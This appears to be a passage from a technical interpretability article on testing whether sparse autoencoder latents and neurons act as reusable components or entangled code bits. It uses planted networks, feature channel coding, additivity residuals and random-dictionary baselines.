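The effects of co-active latents can also add up by coincidence. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the top 50 latents one at a time raised the loss by a total of 5.50, and removing all 50 together raised it by 5.65. These totals are close, but the increases came mostly from different parts of the latents' contributions. When Delisle and Tan removed only the parts outside the dominant direction, the loss rose by a total of 5.07 for one latent at a time, but by only 1.98 for all 50 together. Removing the parts along the dominant direction from all 50 together raised the loss by 4.43.

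Filtering out latents whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more removes most of these cases. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, this excluded between 0.7% and 3.9% of the latents in use.

### Finding the unit behind a residual

The additivity residual describes a whole set of units on one prompt. Suppose the readout is the sum of 1 point from a red unit and 1 point from a detector that needs two other units. The residual is 1/7, but it comes entirely from the interaction between the other two units. To test the red unit, the experimenter has to collect the interaction terms that involve it.

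This is easier than it sounds. For functions with real values, *Near-Optimal UGC-hardness of Approximating Max k-CSP_R* (2015) defines the *influence* of a variable as the average variance caused by changing that variable alone, and shows that it equals the sum of all squared terms containing the variable. Subtracting the square of the unit's separate effect leaves its interactions. If $\Delta_i g$ is the change in the readout from adding unit $i$ to a random subset of the others, the result is

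$$R_i = \frac{p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}[\Delta_i g]}{\mathrm{Var}[g]} .$$

So a unit's share in the interactions is the rescaled variance of its effect across different sets of active units. In the example, $R_i$ is 0 for the red unit and 1/7 for each of the other two. These values don't add up to the residual, because every interaction counts once for each unit involved.

To measure $R_i$ for all 16 units, the experimenter draws a random subset, runs the model, then switches each unit in turn and reruns the model. This takes 17 runs per subset, or 1,700 for 100 subsets. The method requires no fitted model, so $R_i$ fully includes the effects of interactions among many units if the subsets include states where those interactions occur.

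A low $R_i$ on many prompts is evidence that unit $i$ encodes a reusable component only if other units in the same layer have higher values on the same readout. Otherwise, $R_i$ may be low because the later layers are close to linear. A high $R_i$ is also ambiguous, since a red unit and a square unit that feed a red-square detector each score 1/3, yet both could encode reusable components.

The individual values of $\Delta_i g$ help with the second problem. If a detector for a conjunction causes the variation, adding red may raise the readout by any amount or leave it unchanged, but should never lower it. If the unit is a code bit, adding it may complete a red pattern with some sets of partners and disrupt one with others, so its effect on the score for red can change sign. The share of subsets in which the effect reverses is often more informative than the size of $R_i$, provided that the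 reversals are larger than the numerical noise.

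## Checking the tests on networks whose code is known

The cut-offs in these tests are conventions. Effects count as pointing in one direction if their mean cosine is at least 0.80, and a rule for when a weight matters passes if it scores at least 0.75. Nobody knows how many components fall below these values or how many code bits exceed them. Counting these errors requires units of known type, and we don't know the types of the units in an ordinary language model. Experimenters can instead build or train small networks that contain both kinds of unit and measure how often each test misclassifies them.

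### Planting components and code bits

Suppose each input shows a coloured shape next to one of sixteen animals, and a hidden layer has 16 units. Eight are component units, one for each of the four colours and four shapes, as in code A. The other eight are code-bit units, which together encode the animal. Each animal turns on two of them, and a random shuffle assigns the pairs so that every unit is on for four animals. Every unit in the layer is on for a quarter of the 256 inputs, and every input turns on exactly four units, as in a top-k layer with k = 4, so frequency and sparsity don't reveal a unit's type.

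The experimenter keeps this layer fixed and trains several nonlinear layers on top of it to predict the colour, the shape and the animal. A second person runs every test without knowing which units are which. This person shouldn't see the activations, because they would make the units easy to identify in such a simple world. If a test requires a guess about what a unit stands for, one automatic rule can supply it for all 16 units by choosing the property that best predicts when each unit is active.

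The tester chooses the cut-offs on half of the networks and applies them to the rest, which have new shuffles and new later layers. The results are two error rates for each test: the share of components that fail and the share of code bits that pass. Let $s$ be the share of components that pass, $\alpha$ the share of code bits that pass, and $\pi$ the share of components among all the units tested. The probability that a unit that passes is a component is then

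$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)\alpha} .$$

If a test passes 90% of components ($s = 0.9$) and 10% of other units ($\alpha = 0.1$), then 90% of the units that pass are components when half of all units are, but only 32% when one in twenty is. A test that works well on planted units can therefore give mostly false positives in a layer where components are rare.

Small samples can also make a test look better than it is. If none of 100 independent code bits passes, the true pass rate could still be about 3%. Units in one network aren't independent because they share the same later layers, so it is better to test many small networks than one large one.

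The error rates also need to be measured separately for different numbers of later layers, because with a single linear layer on top, every code bit would pass the consistency and additivity tests. A cut-off that can't separate the two types in these networks is unlikely to work in a language model, and even one that can may fail there.

### Feature channel coding

Hand-made codes may look nothing like those that training produces. Adler and colleagues provide a second kind of test case with small trained networks whose codes can be read from the weights. In their theory, *feature channel coding*, a network computes a feature on a particular set of neurons, and each neuron in the set computes the whole feature.

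In their hand-built example, the feature "$x_3$ and $x_6$" has a code of two neurons, numbers 4 and 10. Both have a weight of 1 from each of the two inputs and a bias of −1, so each computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_6 - 1),$$

the same kind of conjunction as the red-square detector. Other features use other sets of neurons, and the sets can overlap. For example, "$x_2$ and $x_4$" and "$x_7$ and $x_9$" share neuron 2. Sharing adds noise, because a neuron may be active for the wrong feature. Longer codes help, since each neuron then matters less.

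Gradient descent finds similar codes. Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output to detect whether both inputs were on in any of eight pairs. They looked for neurons with positive weights from both inputs of a pair and a positive weight to the output. The code for "$x_3$ and $x_{11}$" consisted of six neurons, and the code for "$x_9$ and $x_{13}$" consisted of four, including two from the first code.

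Neuron 4 in this network belongs to the codes of four pairs. It responds similarly to $x_3$ and $x_{11}$, which form a pair, and to $x_3$ and $x_4$, which don't. The network distinguishes these cases using its other neurons. The codes of $x_3$ and $x_{11}$ have six neurons in common, while those of $x_3$ and $x_4$ have only two, and a neuron with a negative output weight helps cancel the signal from those two. Neuron 4 is therefore a code bit, even though the network had enough neurons to give each pair two of its own. Adler and colleagues suspect that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones.

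They also trained networks on longer formulas to see how many clauses the codes could hold. These networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons, and the formulas had between 2 and 64 clauses of four inputs each. Errors began to accumulate when there were roughly as many clauses as hidden neurons.

A count of the weights explains why. About half of the neurons have a positive output weight, and about half of the weights into those neurons are positive. With $j$ neurons and $\ell$ inputs, that makes about $j\ell/4$ positive weights. Each neuron in a clause's code uses four of them, so if there are $k$ clauses and little overlap, the average code can have at most about

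$$\frac{j\ell}{16k}$$

neurons. For 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, the limit is two, and the trained networks came very close to it. Errors began when the average fell below 1.5 to 2. Adler and colleagues conclude that the networks have no "Plan B" once the codes no longer fit.

Reading codes from weights also becomes unreliable at this point. If the signs of the weights were random, each of the 16 neurons with a positive output weight would have a 1 in 16 chance of matching a given clause, so the average clause would have one matching neuron by chance. When the real codes have only two neurons, many of the apparent code bits could be accidental, so networks with few clauses are better for checking the tests.

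Even then, the codes don't account for everything the network does. In another experiment, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 128 inputs to detect four consecutive ones. Each possible position had a code of about 13 neurons. Using only these codes, a simple decoder missed 7.7% of the inputs that contained the pattern and wrongly flagged 6.8% of those that didn't. The networks themselves missed 1.7% and wrongly flagged 0.7%.

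These trained networks also have too few layers to check the causal tests. With only one hidden layer, the output before the final sigmoid is a linear function of the hidden units, so neuron 4 passes the tests like any other unit. The experimenter has to add at least one more nonlinear layer.

### Removing neurons from a two-neuron code

The hand-built code for "$x_3$ and $x_6$" shows how much depends on that extra layer. When both inputs are on, neurons 4 and 10 each have an activation of 1, and the next layer receives their sum, 2. The table compares three ways of using this sum.

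| What the next layer puts out | Both neurons | Neuron 4 only | Neuron 10 only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum itself | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if the sum is at least 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 if the sum is at least 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

With the summed readout, removing either neuron halves the signal, and the two effects add. With the low threshold, removing one neuron does nothing because the other is enough. With the high threshold, removing either destroys the feature. The neurons are the same in all three rows, and each is active exactly when the feature is present, so both are component units and one duplicates the other. The interaction therefore depends entirely on the threshold in the next layer.

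A longer code can make its neurons even harder to detect. If a feature has six equally strong neurons and the next layer needs any four of them, removing one or two has no effect, and no pair shows an interaction in the intact network. The experimenter would have to remove three neurons to see any damage. This looks like self-repair in large models, although no other neuron has changed its activation.

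Now suppose neuron 10 serves feature Q ("$x_7$ and $x_9$") as well as feature P ("$x_3$ and $x_6$"). It receives all four inputs and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 + x_6 + x_7 + x_9 - 1)$, so it is now a code bit. One detector adds neurons 4 and 10 to detect P, and another adds neurons 10 and 2 to detect Q. Both detectors have the high threshold.

| Inputs that are on | Activation of neuron 10 | Detected | Detected without neuron 10 |
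|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3, x_6$ | 1 | P | nothing |
| $x_7, x_9$ | 1 | Q | nothing |
| $x_3, x_6, x_7, x_9$ | 3 | P and Q | nothing |
| $x_3, x_6, x_7$ | 2 | P and, wrongly, Q | nothing |
| $x_3, x_7$ | 1 | nothing | nothing |

An experimenter who tested only the first row, however many times, would conclude that neuron 10 is a perfect unit for P. Testing only the second row would lead to the same conclusion about Q. The effect vectors in these two rows are at right angles, so comparing them shows that the neuron's role changes with context. In the fourth row, removing the neuron makes the network miss a feature that is present and also corrects a false alarm. In the last row, the neuron is active but has no effect because neither feature is present.

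The low threshold gives an even more misleading result. When only $x_3$ and $x_6$ are on, neuron 10 alone triggers the detector for Q by mistake. Removing neuron 10 stops this false detection, while neuron 4 keeps the detector for P on. When $x_7$ and $x_9$ are on, the same removal stops a false detection of P and leaves the detection of Q intact. So the neuron seems to stand for Q on inputs that contain P, and for P on inputs that contain Q.

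With the summed readout, removing neuron 10 lowers both scores by its activation in every row, so its effects always have the same sign and the code bit passes. A good set of planted networks should therefore vary the thresholds, the length of the codes and how much they overlap.

### Partial checks with known answers

Several researchers have checked parts of this process using cases with planted answers. Ma and colleagues constructed artificial readouts with additivity residuals of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and their method recovered all three values. For a purely additive readout, it gave a residual of about $6 \times 10^{-12}$. This confirms that the method measures additivity accurately, but not that additive units are components.

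Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested removal and steering. A small network compressed 32 known features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained top-k SAEs with 128 latents on this eight-dimensional representation, then matched each feature to the latent whose output direction was closest to the feature's, ignoring sign. In the better SAE, which kept four latents active, all 22 features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.90. But two of the matched latents were never active in 500 inputs that contained the feature, so removing them had no effect. In a worse SAE with 13 active latents, this happened for three of 18 matches.

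The two failures in the better SAE occurred because the network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, such as features 1 and 8. The SAE learned one latent for the line they share, and because the latent's activation can't be negative, it is active only for feature 1. Removing the latent therefore has no effect on feature 8, but forcing its activation below zero makes feature 8 appear. In five such pairs, steering this way changed the target feature 143 to 310 times as much as the average other feature.

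The removal test gave the right result in these cases, because the latent does nothing for feature 8 in normal operation. The mistake was to match the latent to that feature by direction alone. The answer key for a planted network should therefore also record when each unit is active. Bal's results can't provide the second error rate either, because all the planted features were components. The removal test also presented one feature at a time, so it couldn't show whether the effects changed with context.

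An SAE can also miss most of the planted features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and gave each SAE 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found three of the 3,200 directions. A top-k SAE found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, the top-k SAE found 43%, and the other types found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features. So the experimenter has to check which planted features an SAE has found before testing its latents against the planted code.

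Planted answers can also expose a bad test. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 audit by Chanin of a score that measures how well removing selected latents eliminates an unwanted correlation. Chanin applied the score to an ideal dictionary, with 4,096 of the true directions and their exact activations. The dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs, which would have looked very good if the right answer had been unknown.

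### Dictionaries with random parts

In a real language model the true code is unknown, but an experimenter can still run a test on units that are unlikely to pass it. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with part of each SAE random, then scored them on RAVEL, the benchmark that transplants facts between cities. An intervention that does nothing scores 0.5 on RAVEL. The JumpReLU type in the table learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

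| SAE (layer 12, about 160 active latents) | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 | 0.722 |
| Output directions stay close to a random start | 0.728 | 0.739 |
| Output directions fixed at random | 0.562 | 0.591 |
| Encoder directions fixed at random | 0.641 | 0.623 |

Strikingly, the SAEs in the second row did as well as the fully trained ones. SAEs with completely fixed parts scored clearly lower. Shi and colleagues add that even the fixed SAEs still learn their remaining weights, and that this comparison is informative only at layer 12. At a later layer and in a second model, trained and partly random SAEs all scored close to 0.5, so matching the trained SAEs there shows little.

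"Close to a random start" also leaves more room for learning than it seems. Korznikov and colleagues required each output direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. They calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within this range of a starting direction is below $10^{-315}$, and conclude that the SAEs must be combining nearly random directions efficiently. But a latent doesn't need to match a feature that closely to be useful. If $r$ is the random start and $f$ is a feature direction at right angles to it, the SAE may learn

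$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f ,$$

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn when each latent should be active. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with the feature, and the score then fell to 0.681, still most of the way from 0.5 to the trained SAE's 0.720.

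So the finding shows that a high RAVEL score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own components, because a dictionary with heavily constrained directions can get the same score. It doesn't prove that random units are as good as learned ones. Passing any other single test is also weak evidence. In the formula above, if $s$ and $\alpha$ are equal, a pass doesn't change the probability that the unit is a component. Since RAVEL's mask can select many latents at once, a test of single latents needs its own baseline, in which latents from the partly random SAE go through the same procedure.

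Other causal tests separate trained and random dictionaries better. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Makelov and colleagues that used the task about Mary and John in GPT-2 small. The researchers could change only a limited number of latents to reproduce the effect of a different prompt, and SAEs with fixed random output directions did markedly worse than trained ones. The limit may explain the difference, because it usually takes a large set of random directions to approximate a given change.

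The choice of what to randomize in the baseline also matters. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied how much features interfere when a linear readout is used to separate them. They divided the interference by the lowest value possible for that number of features and dimensions, so a perfect score is 1. Purely random codes scored 1.0000 to 1.0005, better than all 40 released dictionaries and weight matrices in the study, which scored 1.0055 to 1.2018. A score close to 1 therefore doesn't by itself show that training finds efficient codes, though researchers had interpreted it that way.

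Random codes couldn't show whether the extra interference came from the language model or from fitting an SAE. Borobia and colleagues therefore also report scores for SAEs fitted by the same recipe to a copy of the model with random weights. These SAEs scored 1.0038 to 1.0065 in all ten layers compared, so most of the excess came from what the model had learned. The score involves no interventions, but the same control would be useful for causal tests. If removing a latent has equally consistent effects in an untrained copy of the model, the consistency comes from the architecture or the readout and isn't evidence of a learned component.

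Like the rotated directions in the additivity test, these baselines can't replace planted code bits, which the later layers have learned to use.

### Networks with top-k layers

No published study appears to have run the whole set of tests on a network trained with top-k layers. Takahashi and colleagues came closest with a steering experiment, in which they raised the activation of single units in such a network and read the resulting text. Besides the units for work, number, history and science, they report that unit 1957 in layer 21 moved the text towards the topic of energy. They sampled the text at a temperature of 0.7, so some continuations would differ even without steering. Comparing repeated samples with and without the intervention would show how much of the change in topic comes from the unit.

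The tests could start with the planted layer with colours, shapes and animals, which would need little compute. Removing every active unit from every input takes 1,024 runs of a very small network, and removing every active pair takes another 1,536. It would be feasible to repeat this on hundreds of networks with different codes and depths.

A larger version could plant units in a top-k language model. Before training, the experimenter could reserve a few dozen of the 1,024 units in one layer. Half would be active on tokens that share a property, such as verbs in the past tense, and half on arbitrary lists of tokens with the same total frequency. The experimenter would then train the rest of the model with these activation rules fixed. Later layers might not use some of the planted units, so the experimenter should first remove each one and exclude those whose removal doesn't affect the model's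 predictions. The model could also learn to use an arbitrary list for some purpose, so the experimenter should start with the small networks, where the task makes this less likely.
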